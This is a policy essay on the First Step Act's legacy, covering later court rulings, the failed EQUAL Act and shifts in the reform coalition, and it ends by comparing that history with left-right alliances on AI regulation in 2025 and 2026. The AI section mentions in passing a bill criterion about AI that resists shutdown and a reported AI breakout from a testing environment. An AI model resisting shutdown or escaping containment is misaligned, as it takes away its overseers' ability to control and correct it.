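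The safety valve case, *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), was about the word "and". A defendant qualifies if he "does not have" more than four criminal history points, an earlier three-point offence, "and" an earlier violent two-point offence. Defence lawyers argued that this excludes only people with all three, a reading Congress could have ruled out by writing "or". The Supreme Court held, six to three, that any one of them is enough to exclude a defendant. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in dissent that thousands of people would lose the chance of a shorter sentence.

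Section 403 ended stacking for anyone on whom a court had not yet "imposed" a sentence when the Act became law. In *Hewitt v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held by five to four that this includes people who need a new sentence because a court has since thrown out their old one. The result is rather arbitrary, because two men who robbed the same bank and received the same stacked sentence can now face terms decades apart if an appeals court found an error in only one of their cases.

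Everyone else with an old stacked sentence needed another way to shorten it, and many sought compassionate release. That requires "extraordinary and compelling reasons," which Congress had never defined beyond saying that rehabilitation alone is not enough. Congress left the definition to the Sentencing Commission, which had too few members to issue one for most of the Act's first four years, so judges decided for themselves which reasons qualified. In 2023 the Commission said that a change in the law could count for some people serving unusually long sentences. Four appeals courts let judges consider the end of stacking, and at least five did not.

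The Supreme Court settled the matter against the prisoners, six to three, in *Rutherford v. United States* (2026). This was a reasonable reading of the deal, since the sponsors had given up retroactivity, and compassionate release would have brought it back for some prisoners. *Fernandez v. United States*, which the Court heard the same day, concerned whether a judge's doubts about a prisoner's guilt can count as a reason for compassionate release.

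On 2 November 2026 the Court heard *Maxwell v. Dinis*, which will decide whether prisoners can go to court at all when the Bureau wrongly denies them credits (Newland, 2026, *Justices Must Untangle Habeas Issues In First Step Act Case*). If they cannot, they will have to rely mainly on the Bureau to find and correct its own mistakes.

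## What became of the coalition after 2018

Congress has not passed another law that shortens federal sentences since the First Step Act. It came closest in December 2022, when senators from both parties agreed to reduce the penalties for crack cocaine, but the deal collapsed within days. Some of the old partners still campaign together, mainly in the states. Others have closed, lost their access to Trump, or come to depend on that access.

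### Two forecasts

Before the 2016 election, Steven Teles worried that Trump might undo the conservative change of mind that Teles and Dagan had described. Frum (2016) interviewed him by email that June for *The Precarious New Republican Orthodoxy Crime*. Teles argued that Republican politicians could safely follow reform-minded conservatives because voters had stopped caring much about crime. If crime rose, politicians would be less free to do so, and protests against the police would offer them "a very tempting target". He also thought Trump could turn Republican voters against pro-reform organizations. He was more hopeful about states such as Texas and Georgia, which were on their third or fourth round of reform and had learned that it did not lead to crime waves.

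David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, was gloomier and suggested that Republican voters had never been as hostile to government as the well-funded groups that claimed to speak for them. Teles largely agreed and called his own theory a "pre-Trump" model of the party.

In February 2019, Hopwood expected the opposite, that Congress would keep passing modest reforms with votes from both parties. He saw two main risks, that reform groups would hold out for a perfect bill or let party loyalty decide whom they supported. As an example of party loyalty, he cited an award that the defence lawyers' association gave to Sally Yates. As Obama's deputy attorney general, Yates had overridden recommendations for clemency, but reformers admired her for defying Trump.

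Hopwood was right about small reforms. In December 2020 Congress restored the college grants it had taken from prisoners in 1994, and in 2024 it set up independent inspections of federal prisons. Neither law shortened anyone's sentence. The EQUAL Act was the test of whether Congress would shorten sentences again.

### The EQUAL Act

The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 had left a sentencing disparity of about 18 to 1 between crack and powder cocaine. In 2021 Cory Booker and Dick Durbin introduced the EQUAL Act in the Senate to remove the disparity for both people already in prison and future defendants. Hakeem Jeffries and Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, sponsored it in the House, which passed it on 28 September 2021 by 361 votes to 66, according to Princeton University (2024).

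That was one more vote than the prison-only bill had received in May 2018, and this bill dealt only with sentencing. Democrats held about 220 seats, so at least 140 Republicans must have voted for it.

By April 2022, 11 Republican senators officially supported the bill, as the ACLU (2022) noted when it joined more than 50 other organizations in asking for a vote. The Democratic caucus had 50 members, so if all of them and the 11 Republicans voted for it, the bill would have 61 votes, one more than it needed to overcome a filibuster.

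But Chuck Grassley, who in 2018 had refused to accept a prison bill without sentencing reform, did not support the EQUAL Act and was holding out for a weaker sentencing bill. The day after the House vote, he told Iowa reporters that the act would "bring down the whole package" of reforms he was preparing with Durbin, according to Interrogating Justice's *The EQUAL Act*. He then introduced a rival bill. Filter's *Will Senate End Crack-Powder Sentence Disparity, as Time Runs Out?* reports that it would have narrowed the crack-to-powder sentencing ratio to 2.5 to 1, partly by making powder penalties harsher.

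| | Crack that triggers a five-year minimum | Powder that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Law since 2010 | 28 grams | 500 grams |
| EQUAL Act | 500 grams | 500 grams |
| Grassley's bill | 160 grams (from the 2.5-to-1 ratio) | 400 grams |

Grassley defended a fixed ratio between crack and powder sentences on the grounds that people convicted of the two offences reoffend at different rates, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senators Introduce Bill to Reduce Crack Powder Sentencing Disparity*. This argument is weak, because the sentencing guidelines already add time for a person's criminal record. *Reason* reported that Tom Cotton would instead make the penalties equal by raising those for powder.

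The reformers again had to decide whether to accept part of what they wanted. Many of the EQUAL Act's supporters rejected a 2.5 to 1 ratio outright, according to a speaker on Ohio State University's *Season 1.5 Episode 1.5* (2023), a podcast about drug policy. But by December 2022 the negotiators had accepted it and planned to add it to the year-end spending bill.

Then, on Friday 16 December, Attorney General Merrick Garland told federal prosecutors to treat crack cases like powder cases when choosing charges and recommending sentences. Grassley complained that Garland had taken "lawmaking into his own hands" and put a hard-won compromise at risk. By Monday the talks had largely stopped. Slattery, who covered them for Reuters, also cited an anonymous source who said Mitch McConnell had unexpectedly opposed the deal. McConnell's office declined to comment. Bloomberg Law's *Cocaine Sentencing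 Bill Left Out of Year-End Spending Measure* (2022) reported that the spending bill did not include the compromise.

Booker asked the Senate to pass the full EQUAL Act instead, under a procedure that any one senator can block. Cotton argued that the middle of an overdose crisis was the wrong time to go easier on traffickers, and the bill died with that Congress.

Advocates blamed both Republicans and the Senate's Democratic leaders. Van Jones's organization Dream.org criticized the leaders in *Senate Leadership Rejects Bipartisan Compromise to End Racist War on Drugs* (2022). *A bill that would have impacted racial disparity in cocaine crimes died* (2023), an NPR report published by Central Florida Public Media, quotes Kevin Ring, the president of FAMM, who said that Republicans had stopped the bill from passing quickly, but that it was also "a failure of leadership to not give us a vote".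 The report notes that Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, replied that he strongly believed in the bill and was not giving up on it.

Ring's complaint seems fair. Schumer had more than a year to schedule a vote. He may have avoided it because it would have taken up Senate time and given Cotton a chance to force votes on crime in an election year. In 2018 the president had pressed a reluctant majority leader of his own party until the leader gave way, but nobody did the same to Schumer.

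Holding out also worked less well than in 2018, because the powerful Republican insider was now on the other side of the negotiation. Because supporters spent months refusing a 2.5-to-1 ratio, they reached a deal only days before the session ended, when one memo could upset it. An earlier deal might also have failed, given McConnell's reported opposition. But the delay again hurt people already in prison. Dream.org said that 8,000 families had been hoping for a relative's release. Garland's memo did nothing for them, and a later attorney general could withdraw it.

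The sponsors reintroduced the EQUAL Act in the next Congress, with Lindsey Graham as the leading Senate Republican (*Bipartisan, Bicameral Coalition Including Senators Booker (D-NJ) and Graham (R-SC)*). The bill has not become law.

### Crime, protests and the 2024 primaries

Homicides in the United States rose by nearly 30 percent in 2020, the largest one-year increase the FBI had recorded. That May, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and in the protests that followed, some activists called for abolishing police and prisons. Davis Vanguard's *Criminal Justice Reform Advances Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a summary of a Washington Monthly article, reports that the idea never won wide support but made cooperation between the parties harder, which is roughly what Teles had expected.

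But the timing does not quite fit his forecast. The House passed the EQUAL Act in 2021, when the homicide rate was still high and the protests were recent. The effect was clearer by 2023, when the Senate voted 81 to 14 to block a new criminal code for Washington, D.C., that would have lowered the maximum sentences for some violent crimes, and President Biden signed the measure. Many Democrats who voted for it had also supported the First Step Act.

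In May 2023, as he began his campaign for the Republican nomination, Florida governor Ron DeSantis attacked the Act itself, calling it "basically a jailbreak bill" and promising to seek its repeal. As a congressman in 2018, he had voted for the House version. He left Congress before the final vote, so he never voted for the sentencing provisions. But his complaint was that the Act let dangerous people out of prison early, and early release was the main purpose of the bill he had supported.

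Despite the attack, DeSantis lost the nomination to Trump, who won easily for reasons that had little to do with prisons. But it showed that an ambitious Republican now saw some advantage in running against the law, whereas Gingrich's rivals in 2012 had seen none in attacking reform.

### Rollbacks and reforms in the states

Several states reversed earlier reforms. Louisiana passed a large package in 2017 to reduce its prison population, but in 2024 a new governor and legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime from that August on. The same year, California voters raised penalties for repeated theft and some drug crimes, undoing part of a measure they had passed in 2014. According to Hopwood, Tennessee was one of five states that had asked reformers about copying the First Step Act. In 2022 it instead required people convicted of certain violent crimes to serve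 their full sentences.

Other states kept passing reforms. Udi Ofer, a former ACLU official who teaches at Princeton, counted at least 654 reform laws between 2021 and 2025, according to Davis Vanguard's *Criminal Justice Reform Still Alive, Despite Federal Setbacks* (2026). States passed 96 in 2024 and 115 in 2025, when 35 states passed at least one. That leaves 443 for 2021 through 2023, or about 148 a year. Reform therefore sped up in 2025 but was still slower than just after the rise in homicide.

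This counts against the view that reform depends on low crime alone, although laws often follow public opinion by a year or two. A count of laws also treats them all as equal, and Louisiana's abolition of parole probably outweighs many small improvements elsewhere. Most of the laws Ofer counted were back-end reforms, so state legislators have mostly settled for what the House offered in May 2018, which was prison reform without sentencing reform.

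Teles's confidence in Georgia has proved partly justified. The state required cash bail for about thirty more offences in 2024, many of them minor, but in 2025 it passed a law to protect victims of domestic violence in the criminal courts.

### What the partners gained and paid

Prison Fellowship, the coalition's evangelical partner, now has a formal role in the federal prison system, where its founder, Colson, was once a prisoner. In May 2026 the Bureau of Prisons approved the ministry's year-long Academy as a programme under the First Step Act, the first from any nonprofit (Prison Fellowship, 2026). The programme was due to start at a federal prison in Oklahoma. Prison Fellowship cites a Texas study in which 6 percent of participants reoffended, less than half the rate of similar prisoners.

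The libertarian partners did much worse. FreedomWorks closed in May 2024, after years of tension between its small-government staff and activists whom Trump had made more populist. The Koch network, where Mark Holden had led the work on criminal justice, spent heavily on Nikki Haley's campaign against Trump in the 2024 primaries. In January 2025 Trump publicly asked people not to recommend anyone who had worked for Americans for Prosperity, the network's main political group. He shut the network out because it had opposed him, and prison reform had little to do with it. But it means that the conservatives who made it safe for Republicans to vote yes in 2018 can no longer do much to reassure this White House.

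On the left, #cut50 became part of Dream.org, and two of its founders went on to lead a larger group, the REFORM Alliance. The rappers Jay-Z and Meek Mill and several wealthy businessmen, including Robert Kraft, the owner of the New England Patriots, started the alliance in January 2019 with a pledge of $50 million. Van Jones was its first chief executive, and Jessica Jackson has run it since August 2024. It works on probation and parole, mostly in the states, where the left-right method of 2018 still succeeds. A California law that it sponsored in 2020 cut the maximum probation term for most felonies from five years to two. In Virginia it worked with the American Conservative Union on a law that stops courts from jailing people for a first minor breach of probation.

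Jackson also stayed in touch with Trump's circle while he was out of office. "We never actually stopped talking to them," she told Deppisch (2024), in *'Unlikely coalition'*, just after he won again. She is a Democrat, and her main lesson from his first term was that people who engage with an administration can make progress on their own issues. Her next goal was the Safer Supervision Act, a bipartisan bill to ease the rules people must follow after federal prison. She described a former prisoner who was sent back to prison after he tried to finance a car to get to work, not knowing that he needed permission to open a bank account.

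#### Alice Johnson and clemency

Alice Johnson gained the most personally. Two years after freeing her, Trump gave her a full pardon, and in early 2025 he made her his "pardon czar" to recommend people for clemency.

Johnson's influence has varied. The Independent's *Trump insiders say they can’t keep up with the ‘chaos’* repeats a report by the news site NOTUS that she struggled to get a meeting with Trump in late 2025 and finally reached him at his Florida club on New Year's Eve. Trump pardoned several football players about two weeks later. The White House denied that anything had changed and said that she met the president regularly. On 3 December 2026 Trump issued more than 60 pardons and commutations, and Johnson was preparing to call families beforehand, according to CBS News' *Trump issues more than 60 pardons and commutations* (2026). *Trump Grants 63 Pardons and Commutations in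 Clemency Push* (Williams, 2026) mentions people convicted of drug crimes and of violating the Clean Air Act, a list that would have suited both wings of the old coalition.

But clemency is a poor substitute for a law. Trump had granted it to roughly 1,609 people after a year back in office, according to *Trump's double pardon underscores sweeping use of clemency* (Klein, Jaramillo and Iyer, 2026). About 1,500 of them were defendants from the Capitol riot of January 2021, which leaves around 100 others. In 2025 more than 16,000 people applied through the Justice Department. Mark Osler, a law professor who specializes in clemency, says in Law360's *Clemency Was 'Broken' Long Before Trump. Can It Be Fixed?* that mercy now goes to the "affluent, powerful and connected".

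FAMM has to use this system anyway. After the Supreme Court's *Rutherford* ruling of 2026, about a dozen people whom judges had already freed could be sent back to prison. One is Patrick Smith, who served 13 years for a nonviolent drug crime, came out in 2024 and works two jobs in Tennessee. He could go back for life, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama man may return to jail after release* (2026). FAMM believes only Trump can prevent this, so it has good reason to be polite to him.

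The civil rights groups kept more distance from the White House and so had less to lose. They won the sentencing provisions in 2018 and never traded their members' votes for access. But they have gained little from the partnership since. Davis Vanguard notes that Trump's second administration has reduced federal oversight of local police and expanded the use of the death penalty. Both changes go against what the groups have worked for.

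### Trump's second term

Trump has kept the First Step Act while campaigning for tougher punishment in almost every other area. He has proposed reopening the prison on Alcatraz and has sent deportees to a huge prison in El Salvador. In July 2025 he signed a bipartisan law that permanently extended fentanyl's mandatory minimum sentences to chemical variants of the drug. When his administration moved state-licensed medical marijuana to a less restricted category in April 2026, it offered nothing to people serving federal sentences for marijuana, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will Trump’s reclassifying of medical marijuana have any effect* (2026).

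An unnamed White House official said in October 2026 that Trump remained proud of the Act, and some of his appointees' actions support this. A Bureau of Prisons directive of June 2025 told staff not to let a shortage of halfway house beds stop an eligible prisoner from going home, and to consider whether the person has stable housing rather than their past employment (Davis Vanguard, *New Policy to Maximize Time Credits under First Step Act*, 2025). The federal prison population fell by more than 4,000 in 2025. Peter Navarro, who has defended the Act since his time in prison, blames Congress for holding back progress, pointing out that the administration asked for $8.9 billion for federal prisons in fiscal 2026 and got $8.4 billion.

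Libertarians outside government also give the administration some credit. Eren and Dershowitz (2026) welcomed the Bureau's new rule on when prisoners start earning credits, in *First Step Act implementation tweaks get closer to the law's intent*, an article for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. They added that only Congress can fix the Act's broader faults.

Durbin and Grassley's First Step Implementation Act would apply the 2018 drug sentencing changes to people already in prison and let judges go below the mandatory minimum for more nonviolent drug offenders. It would allow shorter sentences for people who committed their crimes as children and have served at least 20 years. The bill has been in the Senate Judiciary Committee since late 2025 without any action, according to freelance journalist Dominguez (2026) in *One Bill Trump Is Likely to Support*. Dominguez thinks Trump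 would sign it in 2027.

### A lasting change or a single deal

Conservative opinion may really have changed. At least 140 House Republicans voted to end the crack disparity after homicide had risen sharply, and 64 percent of Republicans agreed with them, according to a poll that Interrogating Justice cites from Grassley's website. DeSantis promised to repeal the First Step Act, but it was not repealed. Republican states still pass reforms, and a Republican administration has made the time credits work better than its Democratic predecessor did.

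The other reading is that the First Step Act was a one-off deal, made possible by low crime and by Jared Kushner. The years 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of which mattered more, because most of the conditions of 2018 returned. Homicide fell by 21 percent in 2025, Trump was president again, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and Grassley chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. Yet Grassley has not advanced even his own bill. The obvious difference is that Kushner did not return to a domestic policy job, and Brooke Rollins, his ally in 2018, became secretary of agriculture.

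Reading the First Step Act as a single deal explains Congress's behavior better, and the adviser seems to have mattered more than the crime rate. But that reading does not explain why the law has survived. Opinion did change, which made Republicans willing to tolerate reform but did not make them want to spend time on it. Prisons are still what Dagan and Teles called a groupless issue, so no core group in the party will punish Republican leaders who let a reform bill die in committee.

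Teles was also right that Trump could take over defining what the Republican Party believed, but wrong about how Trump would first use that power. In 2018 Trump used it to make shorter sentences respectable among Republicans. Since then he has rarely asked Congress for further reform, and few Republicans have done so on their own.

The Durbin-Grassley bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Durbin did not run for re-election in 2026, so Grassley, who is 93, will need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it.

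## Left-right alliances on AI risk in 2025 and 2026, compared with the First Step Act

Since 2025, some conservatives and progressives have worked together to keep Congress from overriding state AI laws, but they have not persuaded it to pass its own law on AI risk. Several AI bills will expire in January 2027, along with the Durbin-Grassley bill, and two people from the history of the First Step Act will help decide what replaces them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hakeem Jeffries, who sponsored the Act in the House, is set to become Speaker. Chuck Schumer, who never brought the EQUAL Act to a vote, will lead the Senate majority again.

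### The moratorium vote of July 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use their main tax and spending bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. This was an extreme form of preemption (a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject), because Congress had no AI rules of its own to replace the states' rules. Labour unions, child safety groups, AI safety organizations and right-wing populists all opposed the provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, led the effort to remove it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on 1 July.

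In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls this alliance "almost impossibly broad". He says some of its members would have been on the floor of the 2016 Democratic convention and others on the editorial board of Breitbart News, a populist right-wing website.

The vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Leicht thinks the "tech right", the investors and officials around Trump who want light regulation, stopped fighting for the moratorium once it became a prominent issue and seemed likely to lose. After that, a senator gained little by voting for it. Republicans soon tried again, promoting new preemption language in November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections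 for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

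The signers did not have to agree on which systems to ban or who would enforce the ban. Those questions came up in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public. Law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secure systems and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down.

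Bannon's signature has not yet led to Republican votes. The survey names Sanders, Casar and Ro Khanna of California as sponsors, all from the left of the Democratic caucus. Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming Democratic senator from Michigan, has built on their proposal. The statement helped make a ban respectable on both the left and the right, but so far only the left has written a bill.

### The Great American AI Act and its successors

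Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried to trade preemption for federal safety rules. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more supporters from each party.

The safety rules would have applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train frontier models, the most powerful AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), each company would have had to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and hire licensed independent auditors every six months to check that it was following the plan. A risk would have counted as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through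 a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Companies that broke the rules could have been fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. All covered companies would also have had to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger.

In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how companies develop AI models. They could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced their laws on labour, civil rights, privacy and child sexual abuse material. The blocked laws would have included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The new federal rules would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

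Few of the groups that had fought the moratorium liked this exchange. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the AI safety advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said of state lawmakers that "tying their hands would be a generational mistake". He told Roll Call (2026) that the draft turned the floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". ARI had started running advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, aimed at Trahan, days before she published the draft. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also rejected any limit on the states. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft too, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

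The sponsors turned one part of the draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to stop a company from developing or releasing a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and sponsor of the bill, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. In November Trahan published an outline of a further rewrite.

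| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Regulate how companies develop AI models | Put new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Keep rules weaker than the federal ones |
| How long the limit would last | Three years | No expiry date | Full text not released |
| Republican co-author | Obernolte | Obernolte | Obernolte had not signed on |

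The outline describes floor preemption, under which states have to meet the federal standard but may go beyond it. This is most of what Carson had asked for in June. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte.

### The AI committees in the November elections

Both sides spent heavily on the elections of 3 November 2026 through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First supports stricter rules, and its funders include Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

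NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results in races for Congress. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. These totals make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, since many of its candidates had safe seats and no particular record on AI.

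Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Public First spent $15 million to help Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Leading the Future's part in the race that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In November the industry side spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, but failed to save a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the race as the industry side's biggest bet of the general election.

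Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of the winners had campaigned against data centres, so the result should not be read as a mandate for frontier safety. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who beat Republicans partly by appealing to voters who were uneasy about having a data centre nearby.

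### Whether preemption is the new mens rea

Preemption resembles the mens rea demand of 2015 in some ways. One side insists on it, the other suspects it mainly benefits corporations, and it could sink a bill that might otherwise attract votes from both parties.

Mens rea reform was a demand from allies who also wanted shorter sentences, and Koch was willing to drop it. The demand for preemption, by contrast, comes mostly from Trump officials and the companies that the safety rules would restrain. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that activists on the left and right want strong state rules, and that Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". So preemption isn't really the Republican Party's condition for a deal, and a Democrat who accepts it may lose union support and still not win over members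 like Roy.

The industry's public argument is about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the position of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents tech companies. The CCIA's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he assumes would follow. The worry about conflicting rules is reasonable, but the $600 billion estimate adds little support because it depends so heavily on the association's own assumptions.

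Safety advocates would also give up more by accepting preemption than sentencing reformers would have by accepting mens rea reform. A default mens rea rule would not have lengthened anyone's sentence, but preemption would remove state rules for the same companies that safety advocates want to regulate, so they would be trading state safety rules for federal ones.

A better comparison might be the prison-only bill of May 2018. Kushner wanted that bill badly enough to accept sentencing reform in exchange, and the industry may want preemption badly enough to accept audits. If so, safety groups should not agree to preemption for minor concessions. But they have this leverage only while the industry cannot get preemption without making concessions, and the administration has been trying to provide it without any new safety rules. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment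 on a proposed policy under which federal law would override state AI laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By then Colorado had replaced its AI law with a weaker one. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the old law, but no court had ruled.

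Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said at a panel on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This sounds a little like Koch's concession on mens rea but is much weaker, because Schruers still wants one standard for all 50 states, whereas floor preemption would let each state add its own rules to the federal standard.

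### Accepting the draft or holding out

Months before the June draft appeared, Leicht argued for a similar trade. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written in the second half of 2025, he proposed narrow but strong federal rules on frontier safety in exchange for broader preemption of state AI laws. He thought the rules would have to go beyond California's existing requirements, perhaps with some testing of models before release. Dean Ball, another policy writer, had proposed a version with weaker safety terms.

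Leicht expected that as AI became more prominent, voters would care much more about jobs and children than about catastrophic risk. Unions and child safety groups would then lead the campaign for regulation, with safety advocates as junior partners. If safety advocates got a clause on frontier models added to somebody else's popular bill, Leading the Future could get it removed without defeating the bill, and the other partners would have no strong reason to save it. He therefore thought safety advocates would do better to make a deal with the industry while both still had influence. He also thought that January 2027 was a long time to wait given the pace of AI progress, and that even a Democratic Congress probably could not get a partisan bill through the Senate.

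He has since criticized the groups that attacked the June draft. He accepts that they had reasons, since they believed time was on their side and had made commitments to allies who would never trade away state laws. But he complains that ARI's advertisements ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. He admits that he liked the draft and that it "was never going to pass anyway". He worries more that other politicians who care about frontier safety saw what happened to Trahan and may decide not to propose anything unusual.

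The best case for holding out is that safety advocates have more to lose than the reformers who accepted the prison-only bill. Those reformers gave up only their bargaining power. Accepting preemption would also mean giving up state laws and the chance to write new ones when new dangers appear, and the federal replacement might arrive late or work badly. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far but still wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready, according to a release on Capitol Releases. The First Step Act gives reason to worry about delay, since prisoners waited three years for the first releases on earned-time credits.

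The difference matters when we compare the options as before. Suppose the federal rules are worth F to safety advocates and the lost state laws are worth C. If the advocates hold out, they have some chance *r* of getting the same federal rules with floor preemption, under which they would lose nothing.

Accept: F − C

Hold out: r × F

If F is 5 and C is 2, accepting is worth 3, so holding out makes sense only if *r* is above 60 percent. If C is 4, accepting is worth 1, and the threshold falls to 20 percent. These numbers are also invented, but they show how two people could agree about the odds of a better bill and still disagree about the draft. Leicht thought both C and *r* were low, while Carson plainly thought C was high. The formula also assumes that the draft would have passed with safety groups' support, which even Leicht doubts.

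Events since June have mostly favoured the holdouts. States would lose less authority under the July bill than under the June draft, and less still under the November outline. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both versions, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill. But the July bill set no end date for its limits on the states, whereas the June freeze would have ended after three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to that and to letting companies decide whether to release a risky model. The election probably did more than the advertisements to bring about the floor preemption in the November outline.

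Leicht's prediction about salience was partly wrong. He had written that there was no obvious political way for frontier safety to become prominent, and that neither "warning shots" nor movement-building would be enough. A year later a Republican congresswoman cited an AI breakout in support of a bill. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, talked about human extinction in his victory speech. Leicht also assumed that safety advocates could not match Leading the Future's money, but Public First spent more. He was right that other issues would win more votes, since data centres decided more races than extinction did. He may yet be right about the Senate. The holdouts have a better text than in June, but they may not have a Republican co-author.

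### Who can vouch for AI safety

The conservatives who turned their movement against long prison sentences were already trusted members of it. In late 2025 Leicht found nobody like that for AI and wrote that there were "no AI safety senators" in the Republican party. He thought this explained why David Sacks, then the most prominent member of the tech right in the White House, attacked AI safety advocates more than people who wanted to protect jobs from AI. Powerful Republicans also wanted to protect jobs, so attacking that group would have started a fight inside the party.

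By the end of 2026, some Republicans were potential partners in a left-right alliance on AI risk. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had proposed a bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, to make companies liable when their AI agents hack someone. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, ran Public First with Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was one of three chairs of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already had more than two dozen members.

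In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who used to work at Google, sponsored a state bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without opposition. Then the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" and considered the bill "unfixable", and the Senate did not pass it. Four months later Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won by 69.5 percent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He may have won for other reasons, but opposing the White House on AI did not end his career. He told the December panel that he would bring the bill back.

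Fiefia also has the easier argument to make to conservatives, that states are "laboratories of democracy". Opponents of preemption can appeal to states' rights, much as Right on Crime appealed to distrust of government. A federal audit of a private company is harder to defend that way. Dagan and Teles predicted that such alliances would struggle where the goal was more regulation. So far the AI alliance has fit that prediction. It won easily when it was defending the states and has had much more trouble with federal rules.

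Conservative voters may need less persuading to support AI regulation than conservative politicians do. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some politicians have noticed this public support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to support Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

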